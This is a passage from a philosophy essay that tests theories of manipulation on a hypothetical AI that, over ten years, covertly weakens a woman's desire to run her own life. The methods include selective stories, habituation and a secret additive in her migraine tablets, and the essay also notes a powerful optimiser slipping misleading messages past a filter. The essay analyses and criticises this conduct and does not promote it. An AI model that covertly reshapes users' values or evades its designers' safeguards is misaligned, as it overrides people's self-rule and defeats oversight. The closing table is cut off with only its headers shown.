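Hanna thinks the standard should be objective, so that neither the AI's opinion nor Ruth's settles whether her deliberation got worse. In the test case, self-rule is assumed to add nothing to Ruth's welfare in itself, but she may still have been right to care about it. People care about keeping promises to the dead, or about the survival of languages they don't speak, without expecting to benefit. If deciding for oneself matters in that way, Ruth at forty-eight is overlooking something important. But she was mistaken to turn down good flats for the sake of self-rule if it doesn't matter at all, and the AI has corrected that mistake.

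Self-rule may instead be like chemistry, which is worth caring about although nobody has to. In that case Ruth wasn't mistaken at thirty-eight and isn't now. On an account based on mistakes, we could object to the methods that misled her, but not to the change itself.

Caring also comes in degrees. Suppose the right amount to mind is *r*, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier for *d*. Ruth starts at 1, which is 1 − *r* too much, and ends at 0, which is *r* too little. The AI leaves her further from the right amount than it found her only if *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is 0.3, she goes from 0.7 too much to 0.3 too little, which is an improvement overall. But the AI could have stopped at 0.3. Going on to 0 moved her away from the right amount, and the AI had a motive to do this because, in the earlier sum, each further reduction made her better off.

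Anne Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest. On her definition, a manipulator directly influences someone so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are either typically against their self-interest or likely to be against it in the present context. The second alternative can't apply to Ruth, since the case assumes that the change is good for her.

The AI may still count as manipulating Ruth because Barnhill's definition includes the word "typically". When people stop caring who runs their lives, bossy relatives, salesmen or cult leaders often take over, and it tends to go badly. If that is the relevant kind of change, the AI manipulates Ruth even though she happens to benefit. But the definition doesn't specify how narrowly to describe the change. If the relevant kind is no longer minding the decisions of an adviser who is always right, it typically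 goes well, and the AI doesn't manipulate her. The definition may also exclude habituation, because there the AI mostly alters Ruth's circumstances and so arguably doesn't influence her "directly".

Klenk doubts that manipulation has to go against the target's interests. He describes a politician, much like Gorin's candidate Green, who doesn't care about the environment but manipulates voters with good arguments for protecting it.

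### What people would endorse

Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the standard is objective or the influencer's. A rule for AI would have to be clearer. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes one that doesn't depend on what the AI believes or intends, partly because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. Tarsney also rejects an objective standard. An AI that aimed only at what was objectively good for someone might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise, or conceal evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. He thinks AIs should not be paternalistic in this way, at least for the foreseeable future.

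Tarsney defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. She need not draw the right conclusions from this information, or even reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in them, at least roughly, and find out what they think. She endorses a choice if, in these conditions, she regards it as rational or otherwise appropriate for her actual circumstances.

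This test works well for a single decision. Suppose a message from the AI persuades Ruth to move her pension savings, which she would otherwise have left where they were. The message was manipulative if, after two weeks with all the figures, she would think moving them was worse than leaving them, and not manipulative if she would think it was better.

For the desire for self-rule, the result depends on whether Ruth gets the fortnight at thirty-eight or at forty-eight. At thirty-eight she would read that people like her end up with more money, more free time and no interest in who decides, and the last part would alarm her. She might agree to hand over the pension but still refuse to become someone who doesn't care. At forty-eight she would read the same material and approve of all of it. More facts and time wouldn't necessarily make the two Ruths agree, because they disagree about what to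 value. Tarsney defines semi-ideal conditions by information and time, and neither determines which values she should judge by.

Her old values seem the better choice, because Tarsney compares what a person does after hearing a statement with what she would have done otherwise, and without the AI Ruth would have gone on minding. The same point applies to his proposed test of an AI, which compares people's choices before they see its output, after they see it, and under semi-ideal conditions. If researchers gave the fortnight of reading to people who had already lived with the AI for ten years, they would be asking people the AI had changed to judge that change. They would do better to recruit in a town that never had the AI. Tarsney says testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he wants other AI systems to do much of the checking.

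His definition covers only statements, but in habituation the AI says very little to Ruth, and the tablet contains no message. It also applies to one choice at a time. Even with her old values, Ruth would endorse most of the individual handovers, since letting the AI order the washing powder is sensible. She would not endorse losing her desire for self-rule, but nobody presents that to her as a choice. To cover her case, the test would have to include other kinds of influence and depend on whether she would endorse the whole change.

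### The five methods

The table gives the verdicts under each standard. The AI's own standard assumes that the AI accepts Noggle's ideal for desires and thinks Ruth cares too much about self-rule. Ruth's standard includes her views at thirty-eight on how her mind should change. The objective standard assumes that self-rule matters apart from welfare. The table uses the extended form of Tarsney's test, with Ruth's old values.

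| Method | Mistake by the AI's own standard? | By Ruth's standard at thirty-eight? | By an objective standard? | By Tarsney's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No | No | No, unless she concludes more than the arguments support | No, if they leave out nothing relevant |
| Selection | Yes, if it relies on her overrating relief when she is tired | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habituation | Yes, while she still believes she ought to decide | Probably | Yes | Yes |
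| Direct alteration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed programme | No, if she agrees that she minds too much | No, if she accepts this way of changing | Yes | No, if she would still agree after reading everything |

If self-rule doesn't matter apart from welfare, the objective verdicts on habituation and the disclosed programme change to no, except for any lapses of will along the way. Selection would still lead Ruth into a mistake if it made her give the stories of relief too much weight. The tablet would still depend on a mistake, because she takes it falsely believing that it is only for her migraines.

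The standards disagree most about the disclosed programme. Noggle regards conditioning as therapy, not manipulation, when a psychologist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what they have reason to do. If Ruth reads the leaflet and decides that she cares too much about self-rule, the programme likewise brings her desires into line with her beliefs. But if self-rule matters in itself, she has agreed to care less about it than she should, and the town has voted for everyone else to care less too.

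## Does it fail to track people's reasons?

An influence tracks reasons if it would have been different, or would not have happened, had the reasons been different. A working thermometer tracks the temperature in this way, but one stuck at 20 degrees would show 20 even in a blizzard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle suggests that his Mistake Account could be put in these terms. An influence that doesn't track reasons may still lead someone to the right answer, just as the stuck thermometer is right when it happens to be 20 degrees.

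Moti Gorin thinks that failing to track people's reasons is what makes an influence manipulative. He first argued that manipulators need not bypass or subvert anyone's reason, then set out his own account in *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation* (2014) and *Paternalistic Manipulation* (2018). In the later work, which the encyclopedia quotes, he describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons".

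Suppose two advisers, Miriam and Joan, each tell Ruth to move her £40,000 of pension savings from a fund that charges 1.2% a year to one that charges 0.4%, which would save her £320 a year. Both advisers use the same words, the figures are right, and Ruth checks the sum, so she follows a sound argument whichever of them she listens to. If the 0.4% had turned out to be a misprint for 1.4%, Miriam would have phoned Ruth and taken back her advice. Joan would have kept quiet, or started talking about the fund's helpful staff. Only Miriam's advice depended on the argument being sound, so on Gorin's account only Joan manipulates Ruth.

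### Where does the tracking have to happen?

The AI seems more like Miriam. It wants Ruth to mind less because she would live better, and it would stop if that were no longer true. This applies even to the migraine tablet, since the AI would have added nothing to it if minding had been good for her. So in one sense all five methods track reasons, or at least reasons of welfare, and none would be manipulation.

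Gorin must mean that both the influencer's aim and method have to track reasons. In his example, a doctor frames a choice for a depressed patient only because she has good reason to make it, and Gorin still thinks the doctor manipulates her. We can test a method by keeping the AI's aim the same, changing the reasons, and asking whether the method would still have worked on Ruth.

The tablet would have weakened Ruth's desire for self-rule whether self-rule was worthless or the best thing in her life. The Sunday stories would also have worked either way, because the AI could find a few relieved people in any town. Argument is different because, if Ruth's pension would have earned less in the AI's hands, the AI could not have shown her a true figure indicating that it would have earned more.

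Even so, true arguments can leave someone with an impression that doesn't track the reasons. Suppose there are twelve good points about who should run Ruth's pension, and nine of them favour the AI. The AI tells her only the four of those nine she finds most persuasive. If those four had been the only points in its favour, she would have heard the same case. The AI could correct this by also telling her the best points on the other side.

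Habituation passes the test for each of Ruth's choices but fails it for the change in her desire for self-rule. She lets the AI pay her bills because this gives her a free evening, and she would have no reason to let it otherwise, so her choice to hand over the task tracks her reasons for doing so. But even if self-rule matters as much as she thought it did at thirty-eight, her desire for it would have faded just as quickly, because the free evenings would have been just as pleasant. The AI knows this and relies on it, so the failure to track her reasons is deliberate.

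### Using people's reasoning against them

Massimo Renzo developed a related account in two 2025 papers. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, he writes that manipulating people "involves intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons". On his account, the manipulator aims to make people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

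Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, gives two examples of manipulation. A woman might play on a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose anti-discrimination policies at work. Or she might persuade him to support the policies, but only as a way to impress their boss. She manipulates him even in the second case, where he does the right thing.

So a benevolent AI can no longer defend its influence by being right about what Ruth should do. Her best reason to hand over her pension is that the AI manages it better. If she hands it over because she is tired and a stranger in a story sounded relieved, she has done what she had reason to do, but for a poor reason that the AI chose for her.

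Renzo explains how this works by distinguishing a person's actual reasons from her apparent ones. The manipulator creates apparent reasons that don't match the actual ones, and the person then reasons from them herself. Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, so his friends, who want to spend the afternoon well, decide for themselves to paint it. The manipulator must also intend the mismatch. If a maid had accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in the wrong room, Othello would have been just as wrong about his wife, but the maid would not have manipulated him.

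Renzo contrasts this with getting someone drunk or hitting him on the head. Either can stop a person from doing what he has reason to do, but neither uses his reasoning, so neither is manipulation. The migraine tablet is more like a blow on the head than like Tom's trick, so it isn't manipulation in Renzo's sense, though it may be a worse thing to do to Ruth than telling her stories on Sundays.

There is another obstacle to applying his account to Ruth. In the 2021 paper, Renzo doubts that three wartime practices are all of the same kind. An army that uses human shields changes the enemy's circumstances. A militia that brainwashes a child soldier changes the child's values. A spy who plants false information confuses the enemy about what his values require, without changing them. Renzo's account is about cases like the spy's.

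Over ten years, the AI changes one of Ruth's values, which makes her case closer in structure to the child soldier's, though far less horrible. Some of the steps resemble the spy's work, since the Sunday stories mislead her about what a single evening's decision is worth. Renzo admits that the two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart. He also accepts that people can manipulate someone's beliefs or emotions without trying to make that person act. So his account could cover what Ruth cares about, provided there are reasons for or against caring about it.

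### Why Renzo thinks it is wrong

Renzo's other paper, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, answers the philosopher Sophie Gibert, who argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself and that, when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. According to Free & Equal, the journal that published his reply, Renzo defends a new version of the view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. *Manipulation and the Demands of Agency* (2026), also in Free & Equal, calls people who hold this kind of view "Quality of Reasoning theorists". They think the wrong is basic, so they don't derive it from any other.

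Gibert can easily explain what is wrong with the tablet, because Ruth has a right to decide what goes into her body. It is harder to find a right that the Sunday stories infringe. A right not to have one's tiredness exploited would cover them, but it seems invented for the purpose. Renzo can object to the stories because of what they do to Ruth's reasoning, though this advantage will matter less to someone who sees nothing wrong with the stories.

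In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, Renzo connects his view to Immanuel Kant. Kant's Formula of Humanity, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, tells people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". For Kant, the ability to act on reasons is central to humanity. Renzo argues that the manipulator uses this ability for his own purposes. A thief can take Ruth's purse without her thinking at all, but a manipulator's plan depends on what she will conclude.

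A critic might reply that a benevolent manipulator serves no purpose of his own. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Renzo answers that someone who makes another person's happiness his end can still fail to treat that person as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes.

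This answer seems to fit Ruth's case even better than Tonya's. Irving was helping Tonya do what she had already decided to do. At thirty-eight, Ruth had not decided to care less about self-rule and would have refused if anyone had suggested it. Making her care less was the AI's goal alone, though it pursued it for her sake.

But Renzo's answer doesn't explain what makes an influence an imposition. A friend who persuades Ruth to see a doctor has made her health one of his ends too, but he imposes nothing on her if he gives her honest reasons and leaves the decision to her. Whether he imposes on her depends on how he pursues that end, and to judge that we have to go back to the definition of manipulation. The Sunday stories meet that definition, but it doesn't help with habituation, because we were trying to find out whether habituation interferes with Ruth's response to her reasons.

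Michael Cholbi thinks that paternalists substitute their own judgement for another person's, and that how serious this is depends on which of her rational powers they interfere with. These include recognition, the power to see an option as worth considering, and satisfaction, the power to achieve what she has chosen. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina tries to stop her friend Ursula from even considering an option. Ursula has more reason to resent this than interference with her means of achieving what she has chosen, because what she thinks worth choosing is part of who she is.

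By this measure, moving Ruth's pension without asking her would have been a smaller imposition than making her stop caring who moves it. At forty-eight she can still take the decision back, but it hardly occurs to her that she might want to. This may also be why the friend at choir practice seems harmless. He gave a shy man a new desire, whereas the AI took away one that Ruth already had.

In his 2021 paper, Renzo also discusses what manipulators owe the people they have manipulated. In his main example, Al tricks Bianca into believing that an innocent man is about to set off a bomb, so she tries to kill him. Renzo accepts that she is as responsible for the attack as she would have been if an optical illusion had fooled her. But because Al misled her, he has a duty to bear the burden of stopping her if he can. Likewise, someone who manipulates a woman into cutting herself off from her family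 should help them make up.

It's less obvious what the AI would owe Ruth, who is better off and doesn't want her old desire back. Restoring it with another drug would repeat the offence. The natural remedy would be to tell her what the AI did and give her the arguments for and against self-rule that she never heard, though at forty-eight she might not find them interesting.

### Are there reasons to care about self-rule?

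People can often explain a desire by mentioning something else they want. For example, Ruth wants a secure pension so that she can stop teaching at sixty-five. A basic desire can't be explained this way, because the person wants the thing for its own sake. At thirty-eight, Ruth had a basic desire to run her own life, even when it lost her a good flat.

Followers of David Hume hold that a person's reasons come from her desires and that her basic desires don't rest on reasons. If so, an influence on a basic desire has no reasons to track. One might conclude that every such influence is manipulation, including taking a friend to choir practice. Or one might conclude that none is, not even the tablet, because an influence can't fail to track reasons that don't exist.

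A Humean would do better to ask how the change fits with everything else Ruth wants. Graff (2025) proposes a similar test for social media in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. He argues that personal autonomy requires people to act for reasons that fit their commitments and life plans, and that social media algorithms invite them to act for reasons unconnected to those commitments. He doesn't call this manipulation, because often nobody intends it, but the AI does intend its effect on Ruth.

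The AI offers Ruth one free evening at a time and never mentions her commitment to running her own life. If, at thirty-eight, she had weighed all those evenings against that commitment, she would have kept at least some of the decisions. So habituation fails to track the reasons she had then. By forty-eight she no longer has the commitment, and handing over decisions fits well with the rest of her life.

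Objectivists think some things are worth wanting because of what they are like, regardless of what anyone wants. For them, as with the objective standard for mistakes, the answer depends partly on how much self-rule is worth. If it is worth nothing in itself, Ruth now has the right attitude, but she has it because her evenings were pleasant, not because she saw that self-rule didn't matter. If we extend Renzo's account from actions to attitudes, this counts as getting the right result for the wrong reason. So habituation could be manipulation on his account even if self-rule is worthless, a conclusion that is harder to reach on an objective version of the Mistake Account.

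An objectivist who thinks caring about self-rule is optional, like caring about chemistry, will find it harder to say which reasons the AI led people to miss.

The AI's reason for the change is that Ruth will live better if she minds less about who decides. It isn't clear that this is a reason for *her* to mind less. Suppose someone offered her £1,000 to believe that the earth is flat. She would have a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist, but no evidence that it was true. Philosophers call the money the wrong kind of reason for belief. Likewise, the benefits of minding less may give Ruth a reason to get rid of her desire for self-rule without showing that it doesn't matter who decides.

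The comparison isn't perfect, because a wider range of reasons seems to bear on what we should desire than on what we should believe. When someone says that a rude neighbour isn't worth minding, she often means partly that minding is unpleasant. If the benefit of losing a desire counts as a reason against having it, the AI's aim tracks a genuine reason. If it doesn't, then even if the AI is right about Ruth's welfare, we learn little about how much she should care about self-rule.

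The encyclopedia makes the same complaint more generally about accounts based on reasons. Reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and it is hard to judge the definition until we know which kind a manipulator interferes with. In Ruth's case, the answer depends on which kind we choose. The AI tracks her prudential reasons well, because it is right about her welfare, but it does poorly at tracking the reasons she would have given at thirty-eight.

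### A good reason that nobody gave her

Suppose the AI has found a reason of the right kind. For example, deciding for oneself might matter only as protection against people who decide badly, and the AI decides well. It never tells Ruth this, but keeps giving her free evenings. After ten years she no longer cares about self-rule, and she has no reason to care about it.

In the eleventh year, the council replaces the AI with a cheaper system that makes bad decisions. If Ruth had stopped minding because she knew the reason, she would start minding again as soon as she heard about the replacement. But she stopped minding because she had free evenings, and the new system provides those too. Her attitude was right for ten years only because circumstances happened to match it. The old AI would have noticed that the reason no longer held, but it is gone, and it left Ruth with no way of noticing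 for herself.

Paakkunainen's *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (2017) gives another argument against keeping the reason from Ruth. Paakkunainen thinks reasons are premises in good practical reasoning. Someone who knows the relevant facts and deliberates well will be moved by a decisive reason. So if Ruth has a decisive reason to care less about self-rule, the AI should be able to persuade her by telling her the facts and letting her think. If she knew the facts, thought about them well and still wasn't moved, the reason wasn't decisive for her.

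The AI might answer that Ruth doesn't think well about this subject, and the flat she turned down is some evidence of that. But the AI never gave her the chance to think about it. A few reasons disappear when someone mentions them. In an example by the philosopher Mark Schroeder, a man who loves surprise parties has a reason to go into his living room, where his friends are hiding, but telling him the reason would spoil the surprise. Ruth's reason isn't like this, because the AI would still decide well after telling her that it does.

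### The five methods

The table applies both accounts to Ruth. It assumes there are reasons for or against caring about self-rule, and it extends Renzo's account to attitudes.

| Method | Does it track reasons about how much to care? (Gorin) | Does it use her reasoning to make her fall short? (Renzo) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes, if she also hears the best points on the other side | No, unless the AI's choice of points misleads her |
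| Selection | No | Yes |
| Habituation | No, although each handover tracks the reasons for that handover | Probably, since good reasons for small choices lead her past the large one |
| Direct alteration | No | No, because it doesn't use her reasoning |
| Disclosed programme | Only through her decision to take part | No, if she takes part for good reasons |

Selection is manipulation on both accounts, but argument isn't, as long as the AI gives Ruth a fair picture and would change its case if the facts changed.

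The two accounts differ on the tablet. For Gorin, it is an obvious case of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo would probably class it with brainwashing and blows to the head. He can still think it wrongs her, but he needs a different explanation of why.

Habituation looks more like manipulation on this test than on the test of whether the AI bypassed Ruth's reason, because none of her small choices depended on how much self-rule is worth. A strict Humean could still deny that there were any reasons to track, except perhaps the commitments Ruth had at thirty-eight.

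Joining the disclosed programme is like setting an alarm clock. The alarm will ring whether or not there is a good reason to get up, but a person can set it because she has one. Similarly, the free evenings will weaken Ruth's desire for self-rule however valuable self-rule is, but she can join because she has read the leaflet and thinks she cares about self-rule too much. However, a person who wakes at six can still judge whether she needed to get up, while after ten years Ruth may no longer care whether joining was a good idea.

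## Does it matter how the AI chooses its methods?

Miriam and Joan gave Ruth the same advice about her pension in the same words. They differed only in what each would have done if the figures had been wrong. Michael Klenk bases his account of manipulation on this kind of difference in why an influencer chooses a method. On his view, someone acts manipulatively if she wants another person to do, think or feel something and chooses a way to bring this about without regard to whether it will reveal to him any reasons to do so. Klenk says the typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons at all, though she need not be aware of this.

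An influencer can care whether the reasons exist and still manipulate someone. In one of Klenk's examples, Daniel won't go to bed, so his mother promises him chocolate the next day. She may know that he needs the sleep, but promising chocolate doesn't help him see that. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. He uses the word to describe how someone chose her influence, which leaves open whether she did wrong.

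### Careless or indifferent?

Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, he explained that manipulators make no effort to show people reasons, not that they are sloppy, just as someone can be careless of his reputation without being clumsy. The word still misled people. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) admits that it suggested someone lazy, when the typical manipulator is a schemer who plans everything. Iago, for example, carefully plans how to use the handkerchief against Othello. Klenk now uses the word "indifference", which also fits an AI that knows to the hour when Ruth will be tired.

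His later wording also differs slightly in substance. The earlier definition is about whether the influencer disregards reasons, while the later one is about whether the aim of revealing reasons explains her choice of method. An influencer could pay some attention to reasons and still make her final choice on other grounds, and an AI might well be built to do that.

### Ranking messages by effect

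Suppose the AI has three messages for Ruth and predicts how much each would lower *d*, her desire for self-rule on the scale from 0 to 1. A story about a woman who felt relieved to hand over her finances would lower it by 0.04. A true comparison of what Ruth's pension earned with what it could have earned would lower it by 0.03. A fair summary of the points for and against running her own affairs would lower it by 0.01. If the AI chooses the message with the largest predicted effect, it will send the story.

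Suppose that Ruth finds such stories sentimental, so the story would lower *d* by only 0.005. The AI sends the pension comparison instead. If she responds best to sound arguments for the next ten years, the AI will send her nothing else and will seem to her a conscientious adviser. On Klenk's view the AI is still manipulative, because it would have sent the story if the story had worked better. He imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments, but he would still care only about what worked. Claudia Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers".

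Ruth may have nothing to complain about so far, since the AI gave her true premises and valid reasoning. Klenk's definition concerns what the influencer does, and he says it is not an account of what it is to be manipulated. So the AI could act manipulatively towards Ruth without her having been manipulated. But she has reason to worry, because the AI gives her sound arguments only while worse methods don't work on her. If she became easier to sway after a bad winter, it would go back to telling her stories.

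An AI's rule for choosing messages affects what it does when the options change, so other people can test it. This gives Klenk's account an advantage over Noggle's 1996 view, on which a company could stop its AI from being manipulative by retraining its opinions without changing its behaviour. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A discrepancy would be a sign of indifference. However, a match wouldn't rule out indifference, since in Ruth's case an indifferent rule and one that aimed to reveal reasons might both select the pension comparison. The engineers would also have to offer a copy of the AI a more effective but less informative message and see whether it chose that one.

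### Would a filter help?

The obvious remedy is to restrict the AI to messages that reveal reasons. This filter excludes the story about relief, and the AI then ranks the remaining messages by effect. It sends the pension comparison because its effect is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the alternative.

Under Klenk's earlier definition, this AI doesn't seem to be manipulative. It doesn't disregard whether the comparison reveals a reason, because its filter would have blocked a comparison that didn't. Under the later definition, it is less clear whether the AI is manipulative. Its aim of revealing reasons explains why it gave Ruth a comparison instead of a story, but only the effect on her explains why it chose the comparison over the fair summary.

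The fair summary matters because it includes the points in favour of self-rule. Klenk's definition mentions only reasons *for* what the influencer wants, so an AI could satisfy it without ever giving Ruth a reason on the other side. The filter should apply to everything the AI tells her over the years, as well as to each message. The AI could still choose between a chart and a table based on which is more effective, provided they inform her equally well. Teachers do this when they pick the example that will hold a class's attention, and it would be odd to call them indifferent to reasons.

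A powerful optimiser could get misleading messages past even this filter. Suppose the AI drafts 10,000 messages, of which 5,000 only appear to reveal reasons, and the filter catches 99% of those. Fifty get through. If these work better than the honest ones, perhaps because they flatter Ruth, the AI will rank them highest and send them to her first. A cautious adviser who considered ten drafts would probably never have come across one. So the more widely the AI searches for effective messages, the more accurate the filter has to be. It would be safer for the AI to rank messages by how well they inform her, and to use their effect only to break ties.

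Klenk once argued that an intention to maximise some behaviour necessarily rules out any intention to reveal reasons for it. This seems right about an AI that maximises without limits, because it will sacrifice any amount of clarity to increase the behaviour slightly. But an AI that maximises within limits can still intend to reveal reasons, if revealing them is one of those limits.

### Too much influence

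Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* is about the character trait more than single acts. She treats the trait as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that manipulative people try to influence others too much, and also go wrong about whom they influence, how, when and for what ends. People at the opposite extreme hold back when they should speak up, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home.

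An AI that watched Ruth mismanage her pension and said nothing would have this opposite vice. A decent adviser would tell her what the fund costs, perhaps mention it again in the spring, and otherwise leave her alone. The AI in the story spends ten years working on a value she never asked it to change, and does the same to everyone else in town. By Baron's standard that is too much influence, even leaving aside the Sunday evenings.

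The encyclopedia objects that excess alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion, or from pestering someone with good arguments she doesn't want. This is a problem if we use Baron's account as a definition, but she was mainly asking what is wrong with being manipulative. Still, we could use her account to criticize the AI's arguments without showing that they manipulate Ruth.

In her later work, Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. A man who speeds through a village to catch a train is reckless even though he doesn't want to hit anybody. Likewise, the AI wants Ruth to mind less and accepts any method that achieves this, so it doesn't need to want her to reason badly. Baron's account can therefore cover a benevolent influencer who doesn't aim to lead anyone into a mistake.

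Baron adds that people may manipulate others without realising it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents look very much like an attempt to do so. Similarly, an AI might sincerely say that it was only keeping Ruth informed, even though the rule that selected its messages favoured those that weakened her desire for self-rule. Its sincerity wouldn't settle whether it was manipulating her, so the engineers would still need to look at the rule.

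An AI can be indifferent without being reckless. Suppose it checks every message for side effects and stops at once if Ruth becomes anxious or loses sleep. It is hardly reckless about her health, but it may still be indifferent to whether she sees any reason to change, because it doesn't monitor anything that would show this.

### Shouldn't benevolence count for something?

Klenk's charge of indifference is only that the AI doesn't care whether Ruth can see her reasons, even though it does all this for her sake. Daniel's mother likewise cares about his welfare but not about whether he can see his reasons, though she has the excuse that a small boy may not follow an explanation of why sleep matters. Ruth teaches chemistry and could follow anything the AI had to say about self-rule.

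A defender could reply that a benevolent AI would care about revealing reasons to Ruth, because people who understand their reasons live better. Klenk argues that manipulation usually lowers well-being, since it gives people less opportunity to assess why they act as they do. He also notes that having someone else decide can be pleasant at first but leave a person worse at deciding later.

This motive is too weak to rely on. In the test case, Ruth keeps her ability to decide and loses no welfare by the change. An AI that values explanation only for its benefits would stop explaining when it brought no benefit, as in this case. To escape the charge of indifference, the AI would need to care about Ruth's understanding even when a free evening would do her more good.

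Benevolence has a clearer place in Baron's account, because a person can go wrong about the ends of influence as well as its extent and manner. The AI's good ends make its character better than that of a malicious manipulator like Iago, but someone with excellent ends can still interfere far too much. On Klenk's account, good ends could make manipulation permissible, but it would still be manipulation.

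### Can a machine be indifferent?

Indifference, recklessness and vice all sound like states of a mind, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have minds. A definition of manipulation that requires no mental state would apply to any AI, but it would also include cases that aren't manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, which summarises a paper by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, describes a man called Daniel who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive an old relationship after another person triggers the desire. The other person bypasses Daniel's reasoning but doesn't manipulate him.

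Another response is that machines have no intentions and therefore never manipulate anyone. On this view, a person who sent Ruth the Sunday stories would be manipulating her, but an AI that sent the same stories at the same hour would not. The encyclopedia says many readers will likely find both responses unappealing. It adds that children behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions, so a theory that required such intentions would wrongly excuse some of their behavior.

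Some philosophers look for a compromise. According to the encyclopedia, Pepp and her co-authors suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm proposes the phrase "manipulation-like" influence. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, report that Pepp and her co-authors also consider what purpose the concept of manipulation should serve. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise a concept that doesn't require intention so that it includes manipulative algorithms but excludes cases like Daniel's.

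The blame could also lie with the designers. Klenk describes website owners who use software that tries out different designs and automatically keeps whichever produces the most sales. The winning design may make a subscription very hard to cancel, though the owner never asked for that and may not have looked. If a designer takes too little care to prevent such results, we could call the system manipulative for that reason. But suppose the people who built Ruth's AI spent years on precautions, and it found a way around them that nobody could have foreseen. The tablets would still contain the ingredient, even though the designers had not been careless.

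Klenk's own solution is to judge a system by its function, whatever anybody intended. A video site's "watch next" button has the function of keeping people watching, not of showing them reasons to watch, and he thinks this is enough for manipulation. Nearly every automatic system might then count as manipulative, which Klenk acknowledges would be unhelpful. He once doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most couldn't even grasp causes. He later wondered whether this inability would make machines manipulative by nature or mean that the category didn't apply to them at all.

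The second possibility is more plausible for simple devices. A thermostat disregards people's reasons only in the sense that it can't respond to them. Calling something indifferent is informative only if it could have chosen differently, and Ruth's AI could. It can tell a sound argument from a bad one, since it uses only sound ones in *argument*. It can also predict how each message will affect her, compare methods, and change its plan when her habits change, for example by sending the stories on Thursdays if she started marking then.

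For an AI that plans like this, the functional version of Klenk's account seems the best choice. To apply it, we need to know only which goal explains the AI's choices and whether it passed over methods that would have shown people their reasons. We don't have to decide whether the AI is conscious or whether its goals are intentions in the full human sense. Whether the designers were careless is a separate question, which bears more on who should pay for the damage. The looser senses of "manipulate" seem better suited to an algorithm that promotes whatever gets clicks, without any plan for the person clicking.

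### Manipulated without a manipulator

We can also ignore the AI's mind and ask what has happened to Ruth. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. His account also covers mental states, so it could apply to Ruth's loss of desire for self-rule. Othello's jealousy was manipulated because Iago wronged him, and it would have been equally manipulated if Iago had been a robot. If a bad dream had made Othello jealous, the result would have been just as tragic, but he would not have been manipulated, because nobody would have wronged him.

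The injustice has to be the real explanation for the behaviour. In an example Klenk borrows from David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with little except a piano, and she comes to love playing it. The kidnapping is a terrible injustice and part of the cause, but Klenk doesn't think the woman's love of the piano is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

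We can apply the same test to habituation. Imagine a second AI that offers Ruth the same help without trying to change her values, and tells her about any change it expects in them. If she would have stopped minding under this AI too, the free evenings explain her indifference, and the first AI's secrecy does not. She would then be in the same position as the pianist. Her indifference at forty-eight would not be manipulated, even though the first AI acted manipulatively in producing it. If she would instead have noticed the change and kept making some of her own decisions, her indifference is explained by the secrecy.

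It is hard to say which influences are unjust. The tablet violates Ruth's right to decide what goes into her body. For the stories, Klenk can say that failing to care about revealing reasons to someone is itself a small injustice, but then the injustice adds little to the indifference we had already found. The account also covers some strange cases. Klenk applies it to underpasses built so low that they kept some of a city's people from reaching the beach, and concludes that the architecture manipulated these people, though it seems more natural to say that it shut them out.

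Still, Klenk is right to separate what the AI does from what happens to Ruth, and to look for evidence beyond her opinion. He imagines an AI that persuades its users that it is legitimate to influence people covertly and lead them into mistakes. Designers should not revise their theory of manipulation to agree with those users.

### The five methods

The table uses the functional version of Klenk's account. Its last column applies his separate test for whether Ruth has been manipulated.

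| Method | Is the AI indifferent to revealing reasons? (Klenk) | Does it go too far or act recklessly? (Baron) | Does an injustice explain the change in Ruth? (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
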